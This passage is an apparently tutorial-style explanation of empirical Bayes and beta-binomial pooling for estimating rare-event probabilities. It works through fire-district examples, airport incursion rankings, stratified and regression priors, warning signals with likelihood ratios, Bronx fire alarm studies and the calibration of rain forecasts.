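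Broad tiers are often more useful than exact ranks. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares about 100 job training centres in the United States. It reports each centre's probability of belonging to the lower, middle or upper tier, so readers can see which classifications are doubtful.

### Ranking airports by runway incursions

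*Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (Kolomiiets, 2026) shows how uncertain ranks remain even with long records. It analysed 27,079 runway incursions at 565 US airports with control towers over 17 years. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway's protected area. The model was related to the Poisson-gamma, with counts per take-off or landing and normally distributed differences between airports on a logarithmic scale.

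After shrinkage, the 90% interval for an airport's rank was typically 134 places wide, almost a quarter of the table. The model still gave 199 airports at least a 90% probability of having a rate above the national median, and gave another 209 a probability of 10% or less. For the other 157, the probability was between 10% and 90%. Ranks were much more certain at the very top, where the interval for the airport in Joplin, Missouri, was only four places wide.

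Kolomiiets compared these results with a Federal Aviation Administration list of problem locations, chosen by their raw number of incursions. Of the 77 airports on the list, 19 had rank intervals that included the median, so their records are not enough to conclude that their rates are unusual. These airports can still be reasonable choices for safety work, because a busy airport with an average rate can have many incursions to prevent.

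Plug-in empirical Bayes and full Bayes ranked the airports almost identically (rank correlation 0.999). The definition of traffic mattered far more. Leaving out local flights, such as training circuits around the airport, moved 66 airports into or out of the group of 199. Incursions also rose less than proportionally with traffic, so a rate per movement makes busy airports look safer and quiet ones more dangerous. Shrinkage corrects neither problem, because both come from the choice of what to measure.

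The ranking also gave little information about danger. The correlation between an airport's incursion rate and the severity of its incursions was −0.08, and the airports with the highest rates were mostly small fields where minor pilot errors were common.

The airports averaged 48 incursions each, while the fire districts averaged 0.6 fires each in a 30-day record. Ranking all 200 districts from one month of data would therefore be almost meaningless.

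## Deciding which locations share a prior

The estimates for districts A, B and C all use one prior fitted to 200 districts. This is reasonable if the forecaster knows nothing about the districts except their fire records. It is harder to defend if some districts are forest and others farmland, or if a few are far more dangerous than the rest.

### Exchangeability

A shared prior rests on the judgement that the districts are exchangeable, meaning that their labels carry no information about their probabilities. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives the exact definition. The daily probabilities of k districts are exchangeable if their joint density stays the same under every reordering π of the labels:

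f(p₁, …, pₖ) = f(p_π(1), …, p_π(k)).

Exchangeable probabilities can differ. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned exchangeable priors for schools because schools differ widely. Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, replies that Kempthorne mistook "exchangeable" for "identical". Districts whose probabilities follow the Beta(1, 49) prior differ widely, but they are exchangeable as long as nobody can tell in advance which ones are dangerous.

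Exchangeable probabilities also do not have to be independent. If the forecaster is unsure about α and β, frequent fires in 199 districts raise the expected probability of fire in the 200th.

Whether districts are exchangeable depends on what the forecaster knows. A commenter on Gelman's post, who has pooled the randomized trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews, says that someone who knows only that a trial comes from the database can treat it as exchangeable with all the others, but someone who learns that it is a phase 2 trial should compare it with other phase 2 trials. Known differences that help predict the outcome belong in the prior. Variance Explained's *Understanding empirical Bayesian hierarchical modeling (using baseball statistics)* compares two batters who both have 30 hits in 100 turns, only one of whom is left-handed. Left-handers have historically hit slightly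 better, so the equal records should not lead to equal estimates.

### A region with two kinds of district

Suppose 180 of the 200 districts are quiet, with a 0.5% chance of fire each day, and 20 are active, with a 15.5% chance. The average is again 2%. The forecaster knows these figures but not which districts are active, and wants to estimate the daily chance of fire in a district that had one fire in 30 days.

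A single beta prior can match the mean and variance of these probabilities. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.002025, so M = 0.0196/0.002025 − 1, or about 8.7, and α is 0.174. The pooled estimate is (0.174 + 1)/(8.7 + 30) = 3.0%.

The correct calculation uses the two groups:

1. A quiet district has exactly one fire in 30 days with probability 30 × 0.005 × 0.995²⁹ = 13.0%. For an active district, the probability is 30 × 0.155 × 0.845²⁹ = 3.5%.
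2. Multiplying by the groups' shares gives 0.9 × 0.130 = 0.117 for quiet districts and 0.1 × 0.035 = 0.0035 for active ones.
3. The chance that the district is active is therefore 0.0035/(0.117 + 0.0035), or 2.9%.
4. The estimate is 0.971 × 0.5% + 0.029 × 15.5% = 0.9%.

The single beta gives more than three times the correct answer. With more fires, its estimates are too low:

| Fires in 30 days | Estimate, one beta | Chance the district is active | Estimate, two groups |
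|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 52% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 98% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 99.9% | 15.5% |

With the beta prior, each additional fire raises the estimate by the same 2.6 percentage points. In the two-group calculation, a district with one fire is probably quiet, but a district with three is almost certainly active.

The beta prior still lowers the typical error a little, from 2.4 percentage points for raw frequencies to 2.1. This is the best that any fixed weighted average of a district's frequency and a constant can do. The two-group calculation lowers the typical error to 1.4 points.

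The districts in this example are exchangeable, because the forecaster can't tell them apart in advance. The mistake is to assume that their prior is a beta distribution. As Bernardo points out, de Finetti's theorem proves that a prior exists but doesn't specify its shape. The problem can show up in the counts, because the single beta predicts that about ten of the 200 districts will have exactly two fires in 30 days, while the two-group model predicts three or four.

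### Mixtures of betas and impossible events

Real groups also vary internally, so a more flexible prior gives each group its own beta distribution:

prior = w₁ × Beta(α₁, β₁) + w₂ × Beta(α₂, β₂), with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

After y fires in n days, each beta updates as usual, and the weights change too. The new weight of group j is proportional to

wⱼ × B(αⱼ+y, βⱼ+n−y) / B(αⱼ, βⱼ),

which is its old weight times the probability it gave to the record, up to a common constant. The estimate is the average of (αⱼ+y)/(Mⱼ+n) under the new weights.

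*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2023) uses such a mixture to guard against a misleading prior. Eight earlier trials of treatments for a spinal disease suggested a Beta(11, 32) prior for the share of placebo patients who improve. The paper gives this prior a weight of 75% and a flat Beta(1, 1) prior the other 25%. If four of six new placebo patients improved, the weight on the earlier trials would fall to 47.5%, and the estimated share would be 47%, compared with 31% under the Beta(11, 32) prior alone. A mixture can therefore keep an unusual district's estimate closer to its own observed frequency without a fixed limit on shrinkage.

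For a single location, replacing a fixed mixture weight with an uncertain one changes nothing if the mean weight is the same. When many locations share an unknown weight, all their records help to estimate it. A forecaster could fit both betas and the weight to the 200 districts by maximum likelihood, but this means estimating five numbers instead of two, and in the earlier examples a small record determined even M poorly.

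Some districts may have no chance of fire at all, for example because they are entirely water. Statisticians call their empty records structural zeros. The prior for such a region puts a share w₀ of districts at exactly zero and gives the rest a beta distribution. One fire proves that a district is not in the first group. After n days without a fire, the probability that it is in that group is

w₀ / [w₀ + (1−w₀) × B(α, β+n)/B(α, β)],

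and the estimate is α/(M+n) times the probability that it is not.

If 20% of districts cannot burn and the others follow Beta(1, 39), the regional average is still 2%. For a district like A, with no fires in 30 days, the estimate is 1.0%, compared with 1.25% under the single beta prior. After 300 days without a fire, it is 0.09%, compared with 0.29%. The two priors are hard to distinguish from 30 days of records, because they predict 130 and 124 districts without a fire. Over 300 days, they predict 58 and 28. A map is better than either record for identifying districts that cannot burn, such as lakes. The forecaster can remove the lakes from the reference record and forecast zero for them, but should do this only where a fire is impossible, because a single fire there would make the log score infinite.

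### A separate prior for each stratum

When the forecaster knows which group a district belongs to, the simplest approach is to fit one prior per stratum. For a district in stratum g, the estimate is

(α_g + y) / (M_g + n).

Suppose that half of the 200 districts are wooded and average 3% a day, and half are farmland and average 1%. If the overall variance is the same as under Beta(1, 49), each stratum has a prior strength of about 68 instead of 50, because land type explains some of the variation. A's estimate is 2.1% if it is wooded and 0.7% if it is farmland. B's estimate is 5.1% if it is wooded and 3.8% if it is farmland. On average, the split reduces expected squared error by 18% compared with a single prior, before counting the added error from estimating two priors instead of one.

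The error from estimating a separate prior for each stratum grows quickly as the strata get smaller. Estimating the mean of a stratum of k districts, each with n days, raises the expected squared error by a fraction M/(nk), even if M is known. With M = 50 and n = 30, the increase is 0.8% for 200 districts, 8% for 20 and 33% for five. Errors in the fitted M add to this, so dividing the region into 40 strata of five would increase the overall error unless the strata differed a great deal.

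Link and Hahn (1996), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of proportions with application to cowbird parasitism rates*, show how to check whether a split is justified. They tested whether cowbirds, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, parasitize long-distance migrants more often than resident birds and short-distance migrants. They let the hyperparameters differ between the two groups and found that the long-distance migrants' rates were no higher as a group, although individual species among them had remarkably low or high rates. A plausible grouping can therefore fail to improve estimates even when rates differ a lot between locations.

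*When does poor governance presage biosecurity risk?* (Lane, Arthur and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 48,300 Australian border inspections of fruit and nuts, covering 80 product codes and 3,655 suppliers. The share of consignments that contained pests or other biosecurity risks was 55.8% for kiwi fruit and 1.3% for cashews, so a single prior for all products would make little sense. The study used maximum likelihood to fit a separate beta prior for each product code and year, then pooled the suppliers' failure rates toward that prior's mean.

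They then used each year's rates to predict which consignments would contain a regulated pest in the following year. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated consignment has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen clean one. This was 0.90 to 0.94 for the pooled rates and 0.88 to 0.92 for the raw rates of each supplier and product. Most of this accuracy probably comes from differences between products, because results within single products varied considerably.

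Pooled rates did not always score higher. When the predictor was the rate of administrative failures, they scored 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for an unsmoothed average of suppliers' rates within each product. The measure depends only on the ranking of consignments, so it does not show whether the pooled probabilities were accurate. If a signal such as a fire alarm defines the strata, they can change from day to day, which raises further questions about how the signal works.

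### A prior mean that depends on known features

Dividing districts into wooded and farmed ones wastes information if most are partly wooded. Beta-binomial regression instead makes the prior mean a function of a covariate x, which is a known feature such as the wooded share:

ln(μᵢ/(1−μᵢ)) = b₀ + b₁xᵢ, and the estimate is (Mμᵢ + yᵢ)/(M + nᵢ).

Maximum likelihood fits b₀, b₁ and M together. If the fitted mean is 1% for a district without trees and 3% for one that is all forest, this equation gives 1.7% for a district that is half forest. With M = 68, B's estimate would then be 4.3%.

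This model fits only three numbers, however many levels of woodland there are, whereas separate strata need two each. But it assumes a shape for the relationship between woodland and danger. If danger peaks where forest meets farmland, a curve that only rises will be wrong at intermediate levels of woodland. Unlike an ordinary regression forecast, the pooled estimate moves away from the fitted curve as a district's own record grows, so a long history can correct the error.

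### Nested regions

Districts often belong to larger regions, and a nested model pools at both levels. Each region has its own mean μᵣ, drawn from a distribution around the overall mean μ, and each district's probability comes from a beta distribution with mean μᵣ and strength M. For equal records, the calculation has two steps:

region estimate: mᵣ = u × (region's frequency) + (1−u) × μ

district estimate: (M mᵣ + y) / (M + n)

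The weight u is v/(v + s²/k), where v is the variance between the regions' means, s² is the variance of a district's frequency around its region's mean, and k is the number of districts in the region.

Suppose A belongs to a region of five districts that had six fires in 150 district-days, a frequency of 4%. If regional means have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and M is 68 within regions, u is about 0.35 and the region's estimate is 2.7%. A's estimate is then 1.9%. Ignoring the region would give 1.25%, and using its raw 4% as the prior mean would give 2.8%. Nested pooling makes small groups usable because it relies only partly on each group's own average.

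Groups can also overlap. In the Australian data, one supplier may sell several products, so Lane and colleagues also fitted logistic models with separate effects for suppliers, products and years. Adding effects for each supplier-product combination, and then for each supplier-year combination, improved the leave-one-out estimate of predictive accuracy. But in repeated tests on held-out data, the simpler models predicted about as well, and the beta-binomial rates were among the best at ranking risks. The added effects were more useful for identifying which suppliers caused problems than for improving predictions.

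### Priors from neighbouring areas

Administrative regions can put two adjacent districts in different groups. An alternative is to give every district a prior based on its nearest neighbours. Goovaerts (2005), in *Geostatistical analysis of disease data*, describes a method of this kind by Marshall, which takes the mean m and variance s² of the frequencies in a window around the district. With n days in the district and an average of n̄ days in the window, the estimate is

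λ × (y/n) + (1−λ) × m, with λ = v/(v + m/n) and v = s² − m/n̄.

Here m/n is the variance expected by chance for a rare event, and v estimates how much the true rates differ. If v is negative, the method sets λ to zero. The global version uses the same formula with the mean and variance of the whole map.

Goovaerts compared the two versions on simulated cancer deaths in 295 counties of the north-eastern United States, using the 32 nearest counties for the local version. In one set of simulations, similar risks were close together, as in the real data. In another, Goovaerts shuffled the same risks at random among the counties. The table shows mean squared errors, in squared deaths per 100,000 person-years.

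| Cancer and population | Pattern of risk | Raw rates | Global prior | Local prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, white women | Clustered | 4.4 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Breast, white women | Shuffled | 4.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Cervical, Black women | Clustered | 367 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Cervical, Black women | Shuffled | 232 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

Local priors were much better for the more common cancer when risks were clustered. For the rarer cancer in the smaller population, the global prior was better even with clustered risks, presumably because 32 counties had too few deaths to give a reliable local mean and variance. Fires are similarly rare, and a window of 32 districts with 30 days of records each would contain only about 19, so a forecaster with such short records should use larger windows or pool the local means toward the regional one. Poisson kriging, which weights neighbours by distance and population,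 was more accurate than either prior in most clustered cases.

### When the amount of data predicts the rate

In the first row of the table, the global prior did worse than no pooling, probably because populous counties had higher breast cancer rates. The average weighted by population was 30.1 deaths per 100,000 person-years, but the plain average of the counties was 27.3. The estimates for small counties, which depend most on the prior, were therefore pulled toward a mean that was too high for them. Shuffling the risks removed the link between population and risk, and the global prior then performed well.

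Brown's test showed that record length is related to ability in baseball too. In Variance Explained's *Understanding beta binomial regression (using baseball statistics)*, players with 5 to 20 career turns at bat had a median batting average of 16.7%, but a shared prior pulled their estimates up toward the level of established players. The tutorial corrects this by letting the prior mean rise with the logarithm of the number of turns at bat. The fitted mean is 17.8% for a player with 10 turns and 28.4% for one with 10,000.

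Suppose a fire service watched 100 safe districts for 30 days each and 100 dangerous ones for 300 days each, and the average daily probability of a fire was 1% in the safe districts and 3% in the dangerous ones. A shared prior with a mean of 2% and a strength of 50 would give the safe districts an average estimate of 1.6%, which is 60% too high. The dangerous districts would average 2.9%, which is close to correct. If the forecaster calculated the prior mean from all district-days together, that mean would be 2.8%, and the safe districts' average estimate would be more than twice the true average.

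Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studies this bias in estimates of economic mobility for US neighbourhoods. One measure is the chance that a Black child from a fairly poor family reaches the top fifth of incomes. Neighbourhoods with few such children have noisier estimates and tend to offer better chances, so ordinary shrinkage pulls their estimates toward a mean that is too low. Chen's method lets the mean and spread of the prior depend on each estimate's standard error.

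In simulations based on 15 measures of mobility, the new method achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error, compared with an average of 70% for ordinary shrinkage. But for a few measures, choosing the neighbourhoods with the highest estimates after ordinary shrinkage gave worse neighbourhoods, on average, than choosing by the raw estimates. The bias matters more for selection because the best places often had the least data.

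Record length is a risky covariate in daily forecasting. Every district's record grows by one day each day, so a prior mean that rises with n would rise over time even if no district became more dangerous. It is safer to use the reason records differ in length, such as whether the service chose a district for early monitoring, or to fix each district's record length at its value on a set date.

### A ratio test for pooling

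Zhao, Lee and Barnes (2010), in *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings*, propose a test to decide whether to pool at all. They were concerned about decisions such as the Australian statistical office's use of shrinkage for Indigenous population estimates, which lowered the figure for Western Australia by 9% and could affect the funding of services. Their statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them:

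f = [n × variance of the group means] / [average variance within groups].

If all groups have the same true mean, f is close to 1. They advise against shrinkage when f exceeds the 5% cut-off of the F distribution, because they take a significant difference between groups as evidence that the groups are not exchangeable.

This confuses exchangeable with identical, as Kempthorne did. For 200 districts whose daily probabilities follow Beta(1, 49), with 30 days of data each, f is about 1.6 and the cut-off is about 1.17. The test would therefore rule out pooling, even though pooling reduces the average squared error by more than 60% in this case. A high f also reduces shrinkage automatically, because the weight on the overall mean is proportional to 1/f.

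Their own simulations do not support the cut-off of 1.94 either. They drew normal data for nine groups and counted how often shrinkage had a lower total squared error than the raw means. When f was 6, shrinkage still had the lower error, measured against the true means, in 70% of the runs with 20 observations per group. When f was in the hundreds or more, the two methods were about equal, because shrinkage then hardly changes the estimates.

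Shrinkage did worse than the raw mean when both were judged against each group's final average over 100 observations. A forecaster needs to predict only the days still to come, but that average also includes the observations used for the estimate, which favours the raw mean. When 80 observations have been used, for example, they make up 80% of the final average.

The two real examples are also weak evidence. In the first, Zhao, Lee and Barnes predicted 2008 mumps rates in eight Australian states and territories from the rates for 2001 to 2007. They report a total squared error of 267.6 with shrinkage and 202.5 without, but the rounded estimates they list give about 220 with shrinkage. Nearly all of the error, with or without shrinkage, comes from the Northern Territory, where an outbreak had pushed the rate far above its earlier average. Neither method could have predicted that increase from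 the average.

The second example is average birth weights in seven districts of the Northern Territory. Raw averages for 2003 to 2006 were slightly closer than shrunken ones to the averages for 2003 to 2007, but the longer period includes the same four years of data. When the researchers looked only at non-Aboriginal infants, f fell from 34.3 to 3.7, still above the cut-off of 2.57, so they again advised against shrinkage. But shrinkage gave a smaller total squared error in the published figures, about 2,290 compared with 2,680 without it.

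The warning about extreme groups is sound. In one simulation with f at 1.5, shrinkage nearly halved the squared error for the middle group but raised it by 11% for the lowest group and 3% for the highest. The advice to look for strata when f is large is also useful, but f cannot show whether strata exist. It is about 4.5 both for the region with 180 quiet and 20 active districts and for a region whose districts follow the single beta with M = 8.7. To tell them apart, the forecaster has to look at the whole distribution of counts or find out what makes the active districts different.

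## Turning a noisy signal into a probability

Land use and location distinguish districts whose event rates differ all year. Other information, such as a fire-danger warning, a count of news reports or a model's forecast, changes from day to day. To use such a signal, the forecaster has to combine it with the district's own base rate, because the same warning can mean a small risk in one district and a large one in another.

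### What a warning adds to a base rate

Suppose a warning appears on 60% of days with a fire and on 5% of days without one. Among 10,000 days in districts with A's record, the pooled estimate of 1.25% implies 125 days with a fire and 9,875 without. The warning would appear on 75 of the fire days and about 494 of the others, so the chance of a fire on a warning day is 75/569, or 13%. In districts with B's record, the pooled estimate of 5% implies 500 fire days, 300 of them with a warning, and 475 false warnings, so the chance is 300/775, or 39%.

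Bayes' rule gives the same answers more quickly in terms of odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × P(signal, given a fire) / P(signal, given no fire).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, here 0.60/0.05 = 12. A's odds of 1 to 79 become 12 to 79, a probability of 12/91. A day without a warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42, so it cuts the odds by more than half.

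| District | Pooled estimate | Day with a warning | Day without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25% | 13.2% | 0.5% |
| Average district | 2.0% | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| B | 5.0% | 38.7% | 2.2% |
| C | 8.9% | 53.8% | 3.9% |

With these error rates, a warning is right more than half the time only where the base rate is above 1/13, or 7.7%. Residents of C would find the service fairly reliable, but residents of A would find that seven in eight warnings were false alarms. A published success rate, such as the one-half on the Conflict Forecast page, is therefore an average over the places and days it came from, and does not apply to a place with a much lower base rate.

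The forecaster has to pool the frequencies before applying the signal. Starting from the raw frequencies would leave A at 0% even on a warning day, because 12 times zero is zero. B would rise to 57%.

Although A's true probability p is uncertain, using only the mean of its posterior gives an exact result for a single day. The chance of a fire with a warning is 0.60 × p, and the chance of a warning without a fire is 0.05 × (1−p). Both are linear in p, so averaging them over the posterior requires only its mean. Updating each possible value of p separately and averaging the results with the weights from before the warning would give about 12% for A. That is too low because a warning also makes the higher values of p more likely. Once the day's outcome is known, the warning has no further effect on the posterior, so a fire adds 1 to α whether or not a warning came first.

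A signal with many false alarms can still improve a forecast. This one misses 40% of fires, and in the average district four in five of its warnings are false, but using it there lowers the expected Brier score from 0.0196 to 0.0176 and the expected log score from 0.098 to 0.076.

### Estimating the effect of a signal

In practice the forecaster has to learn from the reference record how likely a fire is after a warning. In the example, 200 districts with 30 days each would have about 120 fires, 72 of them with a warning. There would also be about 294 false warnings, so about 366 of the 6,000 district-days would have a warning. There are three main ways to use this record.

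**A beta-binomial for each signal level.** The forecaster can treat warning days and other days as two strata and fit a prior to each, as with wooded and farmed districts. To estimate the probability on a warning day, the forecaster then updates the warning-day prior using only the district's past warning days. This design assumes only that districts are exchangeable within each level. The warning may be excellent in one district and useless in another, and the estimates will reflect that difference if the records are long enough. But the method needs many days at every level, and the 366 warning days average fewer than two per district.

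In the example, the prior for warning days would have a mean of about 17% and a strength of about 7 days. Suppose A had two warnings in its 30 days and no fires, B had three warnings, two of them followed by fires, and C had 32 warnings, 18 of them followed by fires. The estimates for the next warning day are then 14% for A, 32% for B and 49% for C. B's estimate is lower than the 39% from Bayes' rule partly because the method ignores B's third fire, which came without a warning and so falls in the other stratum. A fire on such a day is strong evidence that a district is dangerous.

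More signal levels make the shortage worse. If the highest level of a danger map occurs on 1% of days, 200 districts together would have only about 60 such days in a month, and most districts would have none.

**A pooled base rate and a likelihood ratio.** The forecaster uses all days to fit one prior, as before, and estimates the signal's hit rate and false-alarm rate from the whole region. The 120 fires give a hit rate of 60%, with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The quiet days give a false-alarm rate of 5%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. The 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 10 to 14, which puts A's probability on a warning day between 11% and 15%. With 20 districts and 12 fires, the interval would run from about 7 to 21, and A's probability from 8% to 21%. The precision depends mostly on the number of fires, because quiet days are plentiful.

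This method needs less data because it assumes that the error rates are the same everywhere. If smoke from stubble burning in B triggers warnings on 15% of quiet days, the likelihood ratio there is 4 and the probability of an event after a warning is 17%, less than half the earlier figure.

A forecaster can partly relax this assumption by pooling the false-alarm rates too. Suppose these rates follow a Beta(5, 95) distribution across districts, and A had nine warnings in its 30 quiet days. A's estimated false-alarm rate is then (5+9)/(100+30) = 10.8%, its likelihood ratio is 5.6, and the chance of a fire on a warning day falls from 13% to 6.6%. Hit rates are much harder to estimate locally because the average district has only 0.6 fires a month, and A has had none.

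The likelihood ratio must also describe how the signal varies between days in the same district. If the warning partly reflects which districts are dangerous, combining its ratio with a local base rate counts that information twice. In the earlier region of 180 quiet districts and 20 active ones, a service could warn every day in the active districts and never in the others. Across the region, it would warn on 77.5% of fire days and 8.6% of other days, so its likelihood ratio would appear to be 9. The warning adds no information in an active district whose base rate is already known, but multiplying the odds by 9 would raise the forecast from 15.5% to 62%.

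A milder version of this error is likely in real data. If B has more fires than A only because it has more hot, dry days, and the warning follows heat and drought, then a fire is no more likely on a warning day in B than on one in A. If B has more fires because more people light them, the higher base rate should raise the forecast on warning days too. The forecaster can check which explanation fits by comparing how often B has warnings with the regional average, or by fitting a regression.

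**Regression on the signal.** A logistic regression can include the pooled estimate and the signal together:

ln(odds of a fire) = a + d × ln(pooled odds) + b × signal,

where the signal is 1 on warning days and 0 otherwise. If the assumptions behind the likelihood ratio hold, a large record will give d = 1, a = ln(0.42) = −0.87 and b = ln(12/0.42) = 3.35, and the forecasts will be the same as in the table. If the warning only repeats what the pooled estimates already contain, b will be close to zero, so the regression avoids the error in the region with 20 active districts.

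Regression is also the easiest method to extend to several signals. If two warnings have independent errors and each has a likelihood ratio of 12, multiplying the ratios raises A's probability to 65%. But if both services use the same weather forecast, the second warning may add almost nothing to the 13% from the first. A regression that includes both signals estimates how much each adds to the other.

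The regression assumes that a warning shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every district. For a numerical signal, it also assumes a shape for the relationship, usually a straight line on the log-odds scale. Three coefficients are reasonable for 120 fires but too many for 12. The pooled estimate for each day must come from earlier days or from a separate record. Otherwise, the same fire appears in both the predictor and the outcome, which makes d too large.

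Local data can also be pulled toward the regression forecast, as in beta-binomial regression. Morris describes how Fay and Herriot estimated income per person in the roughly 15,000 US areas with fewer than 500 people. The 1970 census had asked only a fifth of households about income, so the local averages were unstable. They predicted each area's income from house values and tax data, with the tax data serving as the signal, and then took a weighted average of the prediction and the local sample.

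With a month of records from 200 districts, the likelihood ratio and the regression use the data better than separate priors do. Separate priors are worth considering when most districts have dozens of days at each signal level, or when the relationship between the signal and the event clearly differs across districts.

### Fire alarms in the Bronx

New York's fire department had this kind of problem around 1970. Anyone could report a fire by pulling a lever in a street alarm box, and the department had to decide how many companies to send before knowing how serious the alarm was. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* describes a project that the department and the New York City-Rand Institute began in 1968, as demand rose steeply. In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies, permanently moved seven others, and began sending fewer companies in the first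 response to potentially less serious alarms in areas with many fires.

Carter and Rolph (1973), in *Empirical Bayes Methods Applied to Spatial Analysis Problems*, estimated the probability that an alarm from each fire alarm box signalled a building fire rather than a false alarm, burning rubbish or some other emergency. They used yearly Bronx data for 1967 to 1969, grouped the boxes into fairly uniform neighbourhoods, and pulled each box's frequency of building fires toward that of the other boxes in its neighbourhood. A version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1974.

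This is a beta-binomial-style design for a single signal level. The record contains only alarms, so the method needs no hit rate or false-alarm rate. It cannot give the chance of a fire on an ordinary day, but a dispatcher who has just received an alarm does not need that number.

Carter and Rolph had to extend the James-Stein method because some boxes had far more alarms than others. Stein's original estimator shrinks every unit's estimate by the same factor, and Morris warns against using it when the units' variances differ. The extended form, like the beta-binomial model, puts less weight on the group average for boxes with more alarms.

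Suppose 20% of a neighbourhood's alarms are building fires and the prior strength is 20 alarms. A box with no building fires in four alarms gets an estimate of 4/24, or 17%, while one with none in 60 alarms gets 4/80, or 5%. If the department sends a full response whenever the pooled probability is above 10%, it sends one to the first box and a reduced response to the second. With raw frequencies, which are zero for both boxes, it would send a reduced response to both, although four alarms are very little evidence that a box is safe.

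Carter and Rolph tested the estimates by applying a dispatching rule based on them to alarms from 1970, which were not used in the fitting. According to Morris, the pooled estimates predicted the new data more accurately than traditional methods did and would have led to better decisions, but Morris doesn't report how large the gain was. The test is a good model for fire forecasters because it used later data and judged the probabilities by the decisions they produced. However, it covers only one borough and one year, and the gain from a dispatching rule depends on its cut-off, so correcting an estimate from 2% to 5% has no value if the department acts only above 10%.

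*New York City Fire Alarm Prediction Models*, in its volume on serious fires reported from boxes, compares four models, including one based on each box's own history and one-stage and two-stage versions of empirical Bayes. A companion volume with the same title (1974) forecasts the number of alarms. It starts with daily rates for large regions, divides them among the hours of the day, corrects them for recent changes in alarm rates, and then derives rates for small areas. The authors chose this model using Bronx data for 1964 to 1969 and again compared its predictions with data from 1970. Starting with large regions is sensible for rare events because a single street has too few alarms to show a daily pattern.

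### Why shrinking a biased forecast is not enough

Many signals are already probabilities. One way to adjust them is to pull them toward the base rate, as with a district's frequency. Primo, Ferro and colleagues tested this in *Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts of Binary Events* (2009), using forecasts of wet days in Reading, England. A European weather centre produced the forecasts by running its model 50 times for each day. Each run, called an ensemble member, predicted either a wet day (more than 0.1 mm of rain) or a dry one. The simplest probability forecast is the share of members that predict a wet day.

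The data covered December to February from 1997 to 2006, with forecasts made three days ahead. Primo and colleagues used the first four winters (361 days) to fit their methods and the last five to test them. In the first four winters, the members predicted rain 81% of the time, but only 54% of days were wet. In the test winters, the figures were 79% and 52%. On some dry days, all 50 members had predicted rain.

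Primo and colleagues show that several methods climatologists use are versions of the beta-binomial. Here the binomial trials are ensemble members, not days or places, and M is the number of extra members the prior is worth. In one version, the prior mean is the observed long-run frequency, which meteorologists call climatology, and the forecaster chooses M. Primo and colleagues say there is no objective rule for that choice. In another version, Rajagopalan, Lall and Zebiak use the same prior mean but choose the weight on the ensemble that gives the best log score on past forecasts. The fitted weight was 0.48, which makes the prior worth about 54 members.

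Primo and colleagues compared the version by Rajagopalan, Lall and Zebiak with the raw share, with climatology alone, and with a logistic regression that used the beta-binomial forecast as its predictor. The table shows the results for the test winters. The reliability term is the part of the Brier score that measures the mismatch between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Lower is better in both columns.

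| Forecast | Brier score | Reliability term |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of members | 0.308 | 0.131 |
| Climatology, 54% every day | 0.252 | 0.006 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.240 | 0.064 |
| Logistic regression | 0.209 | 0.032 |

The raw forecasts scored worse than forecasting 50% every day, which always scores 0.25. They still contained useful information, because both corrected versions beat climatology. Neither correction changes the order of the days from least to most likely to be wet, so only the reliability term of the score changes. Without that term, all three versions score about 0.177, which is roughly what the ensemble would score if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. The beta-binomial removed about half of the error above that level, and logistic regression removed about three-quarters.

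The beta-binomial did less well because shrinkage cannot remove a consistent bias. If f is the share of members that predict rain, c is climatology and w is the weight on the ensemble, the corrected forecast is

c + w × (f − c), with w between 0 and 1.

1. When f equals c, the forecast does not change.
2. When f is above c, the forecast moves down, but never below c.
3. When f is below c, the forecast moves up, even if the ensemble predicts too much rain on those days as well.
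4. Averaged over all days, the bias falls from (average f − c) to w × (average f − c). It reaches zero only if w is zero, which means ignoring the ensemble.

At Reading, shrinkage lowers the average from 81% to 67% (0.54 + 0.48 × 0.27), which is still 13 percentage points too high. On a day when 40% of members predict rain, shrinkage raises the forecast to 47%, although the ensemble tends to predict rain too often, which suggests lowering it. In simulations, the method gave similar forecasts whether the ensemble predicted the event too often or too rarely.

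A different prior mean could remove the average bias. With the same weight of 0.48, a prior mean of about 30% would bring the average forecast down to 54%. But 30% is not the frequency of wet days, so the prior would be a correction fitted to past errors rather than a description of what a forecaster should believe before seeing the ensemble.

Logistic regression makes this kind of correction directly. Its intercept can lower the log-odds on every day, and its slope can make the forecasts more or less extreme. It kept forecasts for dry days close to zero, whereas the beta-binomial forecasts could only range from 28% to 76%. A service that warned above 80% would therefore never have issued a warning using the beta-binomial. The regression also reduced the highest forecasts. Primo and colleagues point out that any correction of a poor model can have this effect, so a warning threshold needs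 checking whenever the calibration changes.

The result is convincing for Reading, where the bias was large and about 197 of the 361 days were wet. Logistic regression also had the lowest Brier scores for heavier, rarer rain, although the differences shrank as all the scores approached zero. The study covers only one place, one season and one forecast range. A fire service with 12 past fires could not estimate an intercept and slope nearly as well.

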